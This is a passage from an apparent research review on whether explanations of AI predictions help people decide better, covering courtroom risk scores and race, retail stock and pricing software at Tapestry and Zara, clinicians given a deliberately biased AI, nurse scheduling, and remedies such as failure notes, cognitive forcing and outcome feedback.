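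After the researchers accounted for criminal record, race was still associated with how much high scores influenced people, but not with how far people departed from the score. Instead, people went above the score for defendants with more arrests and convictions, and black defendants had more of both on average. The score already included these attributes, so people seem to have counted them twice, as Bauer and colleagues' investors did with competitiveness.

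The score still improved people's accuracy by about the same amount for each race. In both cases, it closed nearly 60% of the gap between people's unaided performance and the model's. People who ignored the score did worst, and those who simply followed it did best.

An explanation might prevent double counting by showing people which attributes the score already includes. Green and Chen tested this later in 2019, with 1,156 new participants, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. One group saw the score with a list of the attributes that had noticeably raised or lowered it. This group's predictions were no more accurate than those of people who saw the score alone. On average, they were still higher than the score for black defendants and lower than it for white defendants.

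This pattern appeared in all five groups that saw the score, though it was weakest among people who had made their own estimate first. Their average departure from the score differed by 0.6 points between black and white defendants, compared with 2.3 points in the group that saw only the score. Only about 4% of participants said they had taken race into account, and 2% said they had deliberately ignored it.

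Another 732 people judged Lending Club loans under the same conditions. Only those who saw explanations relied more on the score when it was more accurate. In the courtroom task, people who saw explanations did the opposite. The loan records did not include race, so the researchers could not test for the same racial pattern in loan decisions.

### Why leaving race out of the model does not remove it

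A stand-in, which researchers usually call a proxy, is an attribute that carries information about a sensitive one. For example, the sample of 300 defendants in Green and Chen's second study included 178 who were black and 122 who were white. About 67% of the black defendants had been arrested before, compared with 38% of the white defendants. A defendant picked at random from this sample has a 59% chance of being black. That chance rises to 72% if the defendant has an earlier arrest and falls to 44% if not.

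A model's scores can differ by race even if the model does not infer anyone's race. If earlier arrests raise the score, black defendants will get higher scores on average. Several weak stand-ins can also combine into a stronger one, as when a biography mentions dance, art and a school. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that software misclassified women surgeons more often than men surgeons, and that such gaps persisted without pronouns and other explicit signs of gender in the input.

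Removing every stand-in would make predictions less accurate because many of them also help to predict the outcome. Earlier arrests may help to predict future risk, but they also reflect whom the police choose to arrest. An attribution of "+8 for earlier arrests" does not show how much is due to each. It looks as relevant to the task as "faculty" does in a professor's biography, so a judge may see no reason to question it.

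Leaving out a sensitive attribute can harm the group that the omission is meant to protect. Suppose that, among borrowers with the same income and debts, 70% of women and 60% of men repay. If there are equal numbers of each, a model without sex would predict 65% for all of them, which is too low for the women. Adding sex would correct this, but the display would then list sex, and Schoeffer and colleagues' results suggest that people would consider the model less fair. Schoeffer and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people became more accepting of sensitive attributes after learning that these made a model more accurate or its errors more equal.

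Hiding a fact from the person who decides can cause a similar problem. Green and Chen cite research on American laws that stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. The laws were supposed to help black applicants, but racial discrimination increased. Employers who could not see a record used race as a stand-in for it and, relying on a stereotype, overestimated how many black applicants had one.

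### When people correct in the other direction

In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) repeated the courtroom task with modern explanation methods and found a different racial pattern. Their 559 participants each judged 30 defendants on a scale from 0 to 10. As before, the profiles included race and sex but the model did not use them. Some participants saw only the model's score. Others also saw either SHAP attributions (all of them, or only the strongest in each direction) or three counterfactuals, which described changes that would have moved the defendant between high and low risk.

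None of the explanations improved accuracy over the score alone. But with every explanation, people adjusted the scores of black defendants further downwards relative to those of white defendants. The difference was 0.15 points with the score alone and reached 0.59 points with the most varied counterfactuals. One participant wrote that they had assumed the algorithm was racist and tended to lower its scores for African Americans.

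Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that publicity about biased algorithms had made people wary. That is plausible, but their experiment also used different court records from Green and Chen's, so the passage of time may not be the reason. The adjustments did not clearly make outcomes fairer. No explanation significantly reduced the racial gap in false positives (defendants whom people wrongly expected to reoffend).

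People who saw the full SHAP list were the only group whose opinion of the model's fairness matched how evenly its false positives were spread among the defendants they had judged. But they did not rely on the model less when it was less fair. The researchers ran 25 tests of this general kind, so a single positive result could be due to chance.

Mallari, Inkpen and colleagues (2020), in *Do I Look Like a Criminal?*, studied the display of race without AI advice. In their first study, 1,600 people each predicted whether 50 defendants would reoffend within two years. A profile could include the defendant's race as a word, a photograph of someone of the same race, both or neither. Neither the word alone nor the photograph alone made a difference. When people saw both, they predicted reoffending for 53.1% of defendants, compared with 54.7% when they saw neither.

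Most of the change came from women judging black defendants, where predictions of reoffending dropped from 63.3% to 59.2%. As with the professors and teachers, the display changed the kind of mistakes people made without reducing the number. Accuracy stayed the same, but participants overall made fewer false predictions that black defendants would reoffend and missed slightly more of those who did.

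In a second study, people judged each profile three times, once with a black face and label, once with a white face and label, and once with neither. They predicted reoffending 54.0% of the time for the black version and 55.0% for the white one. Mallari and colleagues suspect that people overcompensated to avoid appearing biased.

These effects are small, and the significance tests in the first study seem to treat all 80,000 judgements as independent, although each person made 50 of them. The effect of hiding race is also unclear. Hiding it was associated with more predictions of reoffending in the first study, and fewer in the second, than showing both the label and the photograph.

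### Charts of the AI's bias in parole decisions

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried displaying an AI's bias directly. They asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole to candidates whose profiles included a photograph, race, sex and criminal record. The researchers gave the same criminal histories to candidates of each race and sex, and half the candidates in every group had reoffended. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with the AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias.

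The chart uses a definition of fairness based on how often the AI is right when it recommends denying parole:

bias = share of denials that are right for the majority group − the same share for the minority group

A line on the chart marks the total bias, and a bar for each attribute shows how much that attribute contributes to it. To calculate a bar, software would shuffle the attribute's values among the candidates and measure how much the bias changes. But the experiment had no model, and the researchers filled the charts with random numbers. They also made the recommendations right exactly half the time, so neither the charts nor the recommendations could help anyone identify who would reoffend.

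To measure fairness, Daish and colleagues calculated the difference between each participant's accuracy for black candidates and for white candidates, ignoring its direction. This prevents one person's bias against black candidates from cancelling out another's bias against white ones. They did the same for men and women, and for other measures such as the share of candidates denied parole.

| | Alone | Recommendation | Recommendation and chart |
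|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average racial gap in accuracy, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected from luck alone, in points | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The racial gap was significantly smaller with the chart than when people decided alone. The paper calls the improvement over the recommendation without a chart marginal. Overall accuracy did not change.

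The last row of the table, which is not in the paper, suggests a simpler reason for the shrinking gap. It is calculated for unbiased people who are right about 60% of candidates of either race. Someone who judges four black and four white candidates might get three of one group right and two of the other by chance, a gap of 25 points. The expected gap is about half as large with 16 candidates of each race as with four, because chance differences tend to average out over more decisions. The gaps in the experiment were no larger than chance would produce, so they are not evidence that participants were initially biased or that the chart made them fairer. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of decisions, but that result is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic.

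They also report that the share of parole denials that were right rose from 45% when people decided alone to 53% with recommendations and 63% with charts. But half the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who was right more than half the time overall must also have been right about more than half of their denials. The 45% average is therefore puzzling. Perhaps it counted people who denied no one parole as 0%, and denying no one would be more common among people who made eight decisions than among those who made 32.

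Each participant worked under all three conditions, which makes a small sample more informative, but a study of 48 people can still detect only fairly large effects. Judging by the accuracy figures, the chart could have raised or lowered accuracy by up to roughly four percentage points, several times the average benefit of explanations in Haag's meta-analysis. With only 12 participants for each combination of race and sex, the experiment is also too small to show whether black and white people respond differently to such charts.

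## Do professionals decide better with these displays?

Most participants in the lending and courtroom experiments were recruited online for a small payment and had usually never done the job in question. A working loan officer has training, may know things about the applicant that the model was not given, and has a bonus or a reputation to protect. She can check an explanation against more knowledge than these participants had, but she may also be overconfident when she overrules the AI. Few researchers have tested explanations on people doing their own jobs, and some of these researchers measured only whether people accepted the advice or felt confident about it.

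### How many handbags to send to each shop

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, ran a field experiment at a large fashion company. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade. Its employees decide how many of each product to send to each shop. A shop loses sales if it runs out of a product and has stock left over if it receives too much.

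For half of their decisions, the employees, called allocators, received recommendations from a formula they could follow, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model whose reasoning they could not follow. The model used 16 weeks of sales and data such as promotions and holidays.

DeStefano and colleagues found that stock allocators accepted more recommendations from a model they could not understand than from a simple formula. They also performed better with that model, although the two were about equally good. When allocators overruled the formula, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and earned less. This pattern appeared where allocators felt very uncertain about what would sell.

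To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten allocators, two managers and two of the algorithms' developers. When the simple formula recommended something surprising, allocators tried to work out what had gone wrong. They often came up with a story that connected the sales figures to the recommendation, then used that story as a reason to overrule it. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, which means rejecting a recommendation because of an inflated belief in one's own understanding of a complex process.

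Suppose a shop sold 20, 20 and 36 of a handbag in the last three weeks. If the formula gives the latest week half the weight and the other two a quarter each, it predicts sales of 28. An allocator who sees the calculation may remember a street festival last week, decide that the 36 was a fluke, and send only 20. She is right if the festival caused the extra sales, but the shop will run out if the bag has become fashionable. If she saw only a prediction of 28 from a model she couldn't follow, she would have no particular sales figure to dispute.

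The allocators had reason to look for faults in the formula. It ignored promotions and holidays, so someone who knew a promotion had just ended had a good reason to send less stock. But sales and revenue fell when they overruled it, which suggests that their corrections did more harm than good overall. Tapestry's allocators saw how their formula worked and moved too far from it, whereas laypeople who saw a model's coefficients in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments stayed too close to its worst prediction.

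The experiment does not isolate the effect of seeing how a model works, because the two models differed in other ways too. Allocators knew that colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model, and the interviews suggest that this reassured them. DeStefano et al. call this social proofing, and attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of the colleagues' involvement and the allocators' inability to question the model. Isolating the effect would have required giving allocators the same model with and without an explanation.

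### Selling everything or earning the most

Zara, the Spanish clothing retailer, had a similar problem with its clearance sales. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) analysed the decisions of the managers who set sale prices for a whole country, usually every week. The company's software forecast demand and recommended prices to maximise revenue by the end of the sale. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' bonuses rose with revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the software willingly.

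Managers setting Zara's sale prices often didn't follow the software's recommendations. In the winter sale of 2010, they followed 61% of them in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46% in countries where a franchise owned them. The median recommended price cut was zero, while the median cut managers chose was about 20%.

Before the software arrived, managers divided the remaining stock by the current rate of sales and cut the price if the stock would not run out before the sale ended. They seem to have kept doing this. For each extra week an item would take to sell out, they were about one percentage point more likely to override the software's recommendation.

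The old rule can reduce revenue. Suppose a shop has 100 coats that normally cost €80, and unsold coats are worth nothing. At €50 it would sell 80 of them and earn €4,000. At €35 it would sell all 100 but earn only €3,500. A manager who wants to sell every coat will choose €35, while the software will recommend €50.

The screen showed a revenue forecast next to each recommended price, and the software recalculated the forecast when a manager entered a different price, so managers could see how an override would affect expected revenue. But the screen also displayed the old stock figures prominently, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think these caught managers' attention more than revenue did.

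Zara changed the display twice. In summer 2011 it added a score from 0 to 100, which was the revenue earned so far as a percentage of what the initial stock would have brought in at full price. In the coat example, the score would be 50 at the higher price and about 44 at the lower one. Adding the score did not significantly change how often managers followed the software. In summer 2012 Zara also showed managers their own score for the same products in the same week of the previous year, so that they could compare the two.

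After the second change, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the share followed by managers of Zara's own shops. It rose most, by about 15 points, among franchise managers who had followed the software least, and fell by about five points among those who had followed it most. Some of that difference may be chance, since people with an unusually low or high figure in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

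Zara changed every manager's screen at once, so this was not a randomised experiment. The comparison group was the managers of Zara's own shops, although they also had the new display and had helped to improve it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that the second change did more than remind managers that the software existed, because if a reminder were enough, the first change would have worked too. Their argument is reasonable, but some other change among the franchises around 2012 could still explain the result.

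The analysis measured acceptance more directly than decision quality. Revenue scores were higher in 2013 than in 2010, but many things besides the display could have changed in three years. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) notes that managers who overrode the software more often earned less revenue. Together with the pilot, this gives some reason to think that managers did better by following more of the recommendations.

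Zara's case does not contradict Tapestry's, because the two companies made different things easier to understand. Tapestry's allocators could see how the formula arrived at its recommendation. Zara's second change helped managers judge their own results by the standard on which the company based their pay, but it did not explain any recommendation.

Colleagues may have influenced how willing people were to use the software at both companies. The managers of Zara's own shops all set prices at headquarters, could see what their peers did and had given feedback on the software's design. From the start, they followed the software more often than franchise managers did. Similarly, Tapestry's allocators were more willing to accept a model that their colleagues had helped to build. But Zara required the managers of its own shops to use the software, while franchise managers could ignore it, so the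 difference between them may have nothing to do with peers.

### Doctors with a biased AI

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty AI. They gave 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

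Each clinician first judged two cases alone, then six with an AI's predictions. The researchers had made the AI systematically biased for three of those six. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations based on the X-ray image. The outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which was 73.0% without the AI.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
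|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased AI's harm was much larger than the standard AI's benefit. Explanations reduced that harm by only 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they might have helped somewhat or made things slightly worse. With the standard AI, explanations added 1.5 points, which is also small compared with the uncertainty.

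If both small benefits were real, they would be worth having. Explanations would raise the share of predictions that could be biased before the AI did more harm than good overall, from about one in five to about one in three. But the study can't establish that either benefit exists.

The clinicians had clues that the AI was biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Doctors know that weak bones are not a sign of pneumonia, but ribs lie over the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a highlight on bone can look like a highlight on the lung behind it. A doctor who recognised the bad reason would still have had to diagnose the patient from the symptoms and test results.

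These clinicians had the expertise that online participants lack, but no patient depended on their answers. They might check more carefully in a hospital, or less carefully at the end of a long shift.

### Brain scans and sore throats

Explanations also added little when 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on explanations for clinicians, describes an experiment in which each surgeon read 25 scans under three conditions in a fixed order. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The 0.8-point gain after adding the map was not statistically significant, and because the order was fixed, it could reflect practice or a further look at the scan.

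*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of the studies it covers, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias, and not all of those eight measured decisions. In one, 97 clinicians said they understood and trusted a common type of heatmap. Another found that counterfactuals did best of three types of explanation on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but its 118 participants were not experts. Neither result shows that explanations help doctors make better diagnoses.

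*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, but the experiment used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anyone who accepted the advice got the answer right. The researchers acknowledge that agreeing with the AI would have different consequences if some of its advice were wrong. The experiment provides evidence that explanations can reduce under-reliance, but it could not detect over-reliance.

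In the Michigan study, clinicians were 4.4 points more accurate with the standard AI and its explanations than when they worked alone. From that result alone, a hospital could easily have concluded that the display was safe to use. Only the tests with deliberately biased predictions showed that clinicians who saw explanations were still far too willing to follow bad advice.

### Where ward managers look

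Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested explanations on people who plan hospital shifts. Of their 16 participants, 12 were ward managers or assistant ward managers, who regularly draw up schedules, and four were nurses. All used a prototype that forecast how many nurses a ward would need and suggested changes to an existing schedule, such as giving someone a day off when a shift would have too many staff.

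Each participant saw six suggestions with explanations and six without, in an order that varied between participants. The explanations were very short, for example "reduction of overstaffing". The software based each one on the problem that the suggested change would reduce most. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where participants looked.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
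| Suggestions accepted, of 6 | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decisions, from 1 to 7 | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of looking time spent on the suggestions (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of looking time spent on the schedule (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |

The explanations changed where people looked, but not how many suggestions they accepted or how confident they felt. Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations reduced the need to check suggestions against the schedule. Participants may instead have looked in different places simply because they had more text to read beside each suggestion. If they did check less, they could miss bad suggestions, because the schedule contains the information needed to spot them, such as whether a day off on Saturday would leave the night shift without an experienced nurse.

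The experiment measured acceptance and confidence but not whether people accepted the right suggestions. With only 16 people, the study could also have missed a moderate change in acceptance. Participants who felt more confident accepted fewer suggestions, perhaps because they relied more on their own judgement.

Rollwagen and colleagues cite a more favourable study by Shia and colleagues of a scheduling system for 156 nurses, which included SHAP-based explanations of expected workload. The system substantially reduced planning time and errors, but this improvement came from the whole system, which drew up complete schedules automatically. The explanations were associated only with satisfaction, with nurses who engaged with them more being happier with the system.

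### Misreading the forecast

The ward managers and nurses also worked with the forecasts themselves, with and without shaded bands around the predicted values. The bands were 95% prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. Participants could open a short note explaining that a wider band means a less certain forecast. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks.

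Participants identified an average of 94% of the days on which the ward needed more or fewer staff, with or without the bands. They had much more difficulty reading the bands, finding only 41% of the days on which the forecast of nursing demand was most certain.

The bands also made participants less confident in their decisions. Average confidence was 5.0 out of 7 without the bands and 3.9 with them, although both conditions produced about the same performance on questions that did not concern uncertainty. Lower confidence can help if it makes people careful on days when the forecast is unreliable, but people who can't tell which days those are will probably become more hesitant about good forecasts too.

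In a third version, participants could also compare the previous month's forecasts with what had happened. They then found 75% of the days on which the forecast of staff absences was least certain, compared with 44% when they had only the bands. On the similar question about nursing demand, their average fell from 41% to 28%, though this difference could be due to chance. Participants always saw this version last, so practice may explain the improvement on absences.

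Experience with the job was therefore not enough to make the display easy to read. Ward managers know a lot about staffing, but little in their work would have taught them to interpret a prediction interval. Lending experts may be just as unfamiliar with SHAP values.

### What an expert can check on the spot

An explanation is more likely to help a professional if it points to evidence she can check. Suppose an AI rejects a circuit board and highlights one corner. A factory inspector can look at that corner and see whether it has a crack or a harmless smudge, so she can judge the board without knowing how the model works. Participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study could check the highlighted maze routes in the same way.

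The allocators at Tapestry had last week's sales and could check the formula, but they had no way yet to check its forecast for next week. They may have mistaken weaknesses in the calculation for errors in the prediction, although a crude formula can still be right. Their knowledge of local events was useful only when it helped them predict demand, and they seem to have overestimated how often it did.

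The highlighted bones in the Michigan study could at most make a clinician distrust the prediction. A highlight on a cloudy patch of lung would have been more useful, because a doctor can judge whether the patch looks like pneumonia.

Zara's managers could not check whether €50 was the best price for a coat, but they could compare this year's revenue score with last year's. The comparison gave them some evidence of how well their pricing had worked, which the score alone had not. The evidence was imperfect because a poor score could also reflect bad weather or unpopular designs.

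Professionals do not always benefit from an explanation they can check. Neurosurgeons can examine the area that a saliency map highlights, but showing them the map with the AI's prediction helped almost no more than showing the prediction alone. The prediction may have been enough to make them look again, and they already knew where on a scan to look. A map can also highlight pixels that influenced the model without marking the edges of a tumour.

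None of these studies of professionals varied only how easy the evidence was to check. Their tasks, displays and outcomes differ too much for comparisons between them to prove that ease of checking determines whether an explanation is useful. The maze experiments varied ease of checking directly, but they tested laypeople and used explanations that always exposed the AI's mistakes.

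## Which changes to the display or the procedure have helped?

A loan officer who sees an attribution still has to work out when the model is likely to be wrong. The bank could show her how often the model has been wrong for each kind of applicant. It could also tell her which facts the model used, make her think before she sees the prediction, or let her learn from outcomes. A few of these changes have led to better decisions than showing the prediction alone, at least on some cases. Researchers have compared many of them only with other explanations or with people working alone.

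### Telling people where the AI fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short notes about how accurate an AI is on a particular kind of case. Their 225 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, each classified 30 items in one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, naming what a satellite image showed, or identifying birds. A third worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers and, for ten of the 30 items, a note such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

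The researchers simulated the AI, so they could decide where it failed. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items in one weak group and one of five in another. For the reviews, the weak groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. For the birds, they were two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers.

People with notes did better than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. But adding notes to the AI's answers did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate gain. On satellite images, people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, so an AI that was right 73% of the time could do little to help them.

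The notes clearly helped more than the AI's answers alone in one case, identifying woodpeckers. People who saw only the answers identified fewer woodpeckers correctly than people with no AI, and adding the notes removed this harm. A participant who learned that the AI confused two woodpeckers could look at the bird again and choose between them.

The notes could have helped people more with the reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so anyone who learned that the AI was usually wrong about a certain kind of review could have given the opposite answer. Someone who did this for both weak groups and followed the AI on the rest would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%. People with notes averaged about 69%, according to figures that Vaccaro and colleagues quote from this experiment, and did no better on the weak groups than people without notes. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that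 participants did not know what to do with the warning.

A bank that wanted such notes would first have to find the groups for which the model performs poorly, and check them again whenever it updated the model. The benefit might also be smaller than in this experiment, where the AI failed badly on a third of the items. The researchers had also overstated the AI's accuracy, telling everyone it was 90%, so the notes had more to correct. The notes did not change how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it, so a survey about those opinions would not have shown whether the notes worked.

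### Telling people what the AI has already counted

The officer also needs to know which facts the model used. Suppose the model predicts a 20% chance that an applicant will default, and the officer learns that she lost her job last month. Among otherwise similar applicants, those who default are three times as likely to have recently lost a job as those who repay.

If the model has not used the job loss, the odds of default rise from 1/4 to 3/4, so the chance of default is 43% and the bank should decline the loan. If the model has used it, the chance is still 20%, and lending earns the bank €1,000 on average. An officer who declined would be counting the job loss twice. The screen looks the same in both situations unless it lists the attributes the model uses. Similarly, in Amin and colleagues' mathematical model, the value of AI help depends partly on how much its information adds to what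 the person already has.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports three experiments on this problem. In the first, people forecast demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's forecasts. They tended to average the algorithm's forecast with their own, which increased their errors by 20% to 61%.

Averaging a person's forecast with an algorithm's can move the result in the wrong direction. Suppose an algorithm predicts from past sales that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas, and the manager knows that a nearby concert will add 30. She underestimates ordinary sales at 60, so her own forecast is 90. The average of the two forecasts is 95, which is lower than the algorithm's figure, although her only extra information was a reason to raise it. Adding her 30 to the algorithm's 100 gives 130.

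In the second experiment, people who saw which attributes the algorithm used made errors that were 25% smaller, even when they could not see how it used them. The third experiment reduced errors by 34% by steering people away from averaging and encouraging them to adjust the forecast only for information the algorithm lacked. These are large gains from a change that can be as simple as listing the attributes. But people in this task had useful information that the algorithm lacked, and an officer who knows only what is in the profile has no such information to add.

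A company could also ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it has not used, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes this method and proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that it gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors. The manager's adjustment of 30 leaves out her mistake about ordinary sales, which her complete forecast includes. However, she loses some authority, because her judgement becomes one of the algorithm's inputs and the software produces the final figure.

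*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment in which some people saw prompts about relevant facts that the model did not have. The prompts changed how people combined these facts with the model's output, but did not necessarily improve their predictions.

One likely reason is that a prompt encourages people to adjust without showing by how much. An officer who believed that job loss multiplies the odds of default by ten would raise a 20% prediction to 71%, which could do more harm than ignoring the job loss. A statistic on how job loss relates to default might help her, as task information did in the older psychology experiments, if it accounted for overlap with the attributes already in the model.

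### Making people think before they see the advice

Other remedies change the procedure rather than the display. One of them, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first, delaying the AI's answer, or showing it only on request. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explained predictions, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

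Reducing over-reliance does not always improve decisions, because people who become more critical also reject more good advice. Suppose loan officers follow 90% of an AI's right predictions and 70% of its wrong ones, and that making them decide first lowers these figures to 80% and 40%. Out of 100 loans, correct decisions fall from 78 to 76 if the AI is right on 80, but rise from 66 to 72 if it is right on only 60. In this example, making officers decide first helps only when the AI is right less than 75% of the time.

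In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, having people estimate each price first stopped the coefficients from doing harm but did not make them helpful. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' terms, forcing people to estimate first makes them put in some of the effort of checking, whether or not the check is worthwhile. Unlike the highlighted maze routes, it does not make checking easier.

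Tim Miller, a computer scientist, has proposed the bigger change of leaving out the recommendation and giving people the evidence for and against each option. An officer would see which facts point towards repayment and which towards default, then decide for herself. This would prevent over-reliance on a recommendation. But she would have to combine the evidence, which Dawes considered the part that people do badly, and she would lose the prediction's information about how the attributes overlap. The change seems most useful when the AI is poor or the officer has a lot of knowledge that it lacks.

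*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) provides some indirect evidence on what people lose without the AI's answer. It reports experiments on three tasks, with 1,296 people in each. Two tasks concerned defendants, and the third was to choose someone's profession from a short biography. Some participants practised with the AI's predictions and coloured highlights on the important attributes, then judged 20 new cases without either. Others had both throughout.

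People who kept the AI's help were more accurate on the biographies, but keeping it made no significant difference to accuracy on the two courtroom tasks. As expected, people without the AI's answers also agreed with fewer of its wrong ones in several comparisons. These results suggest that removing a recommendation can reduce accuracy on a task where the AI is much better than people, as it was on the biographies. They do not test Miller's proposal, because the people without the AI's answers saw no organised evidence for and against each option.

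### Letting people experiment with the profile

Liu and colleagues designed their experiments mainly to test interactive explanations. Participants could move a slider to make a defendant older or add earlier arrests, and see whether the prediction changed. In the biography task, they could delete words. The researchers hoped this would reveal flaws in the AI's reasoning that fixed highlights do not.

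The interactive display did not make people more accurate than fixed highlights in any of the three tasks, and it did not reduce over-reliance. Participants in the interactive conditions took about 12 minutes, compared with seven for the others. In the courtroom tasks, more of them called the AI's help useful, so a company that chose a display by asking its staff might well have adopted the slower one. No group saw the prediction alone while deciding, so the experiments cannot show whether either display worked better than the prediction alone.

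The researchers also asked participants which attributes had most influenced their decisions about defendants. In one courtroom task, people who had used the interactive display named age and type of offence more often and earlier convictions less often, although earlier convictions were among the best predictors. In the other, they named race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues worry that interaction reinforces people's biases. This part of the study was exploratory. Race also did predict the outcome in the records used for the second task, so giving it more weight there was not necessarily a mistake.

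In a pilot study with 15 people, some participants ignored the controls unless someone prompted them, and others played with them at length. One understood how the controls worked but not what they were for. Changing a defendant's age shows how the prediction depends on age, but the participant still has to decide whether age should affect the prediction.

Half the test cases were of a kind absent from the AI's training data, such as defendants under 25 when it had been trained only on older ones. In one courtroom task, the AI's accuracy fell from about 68% on familiar cases to 55% on unfamiliar ones. People with its help did not significantly outperform it even on the unfamiliar cases. A plain note that the model had not been trained on defendants under 25 might have helped them more than sliders. This experiment did not test such a note, which would resemble the ones Cabrera and colleagues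 used in theirs.

### Letting people learn from outcomes

A loan officer who finds out whether past borrowers repaid can learn when to trust the model, with or without an explanation. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and found that only ten included feedback on outcomes. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice or feedback.

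They then compared results with and without feedback. The figures below are standardised differences between the performance of people using an AI and that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. A positive figure means that people using the AI did better than either alone (complementary performance). Brackets give 95% intervals.

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
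| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Without feedback, people who saw explanations did clearly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. With feedback, they seemed to do better, although the interval for that result includes zero. The results with and without feedback differed by 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes whether the AI is reliable.

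This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Only 24 of the 370 results combined explanations with feedback, against 148 with explanations alone. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked 12 other characteristics one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same, but they say that only new experiments can establish the cause.

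The comparison also leaves out prediction-only support, so it does not show what the explanations alone added. Alufaisan and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues both told participants after each case whether they were right. Neither group found that explanations significantly improved accuracy over the prediction alone.

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, randomly assigned both explanations and feedback. They asked 800 people in one experiment and 711 in another to estimate the chance that couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants saw profiles that included the partners' ages and their ratings of each other. They first judged 12 couples alone, two of them for practice, and then revised each estimate after seeing an AI's prediction.

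Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw either SHAP bars, which showed how much each attribute mattered to the model overall, or LIME bars, which showed how much each attribute mattered to the prediction for that couple. After each revised estimate, half of each group learned whether the couple had gone on a second date. The table combines both experiments and shows how much the average error fell after people saw the prediction.

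| Fall in average error | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 14.6% | 18.5% |
| Prediction and overall importance (SHAP) | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| Prediction and attributions (LIME) | 15.8% | 21.4% |

Feedback reduced people's errors significantly in the first experiment, by about 0.16 standard deviations. In the second, the effect was about a third as large and could easily be due to chance. Neither kind of bar had a significant effect on accuracy in either experiment. The bars look slightly more useful in the feedback column, as Berger and colleagues would expect, but this combined effect was not significant. Ten scored couples may be too few for people to learn much from the bars.

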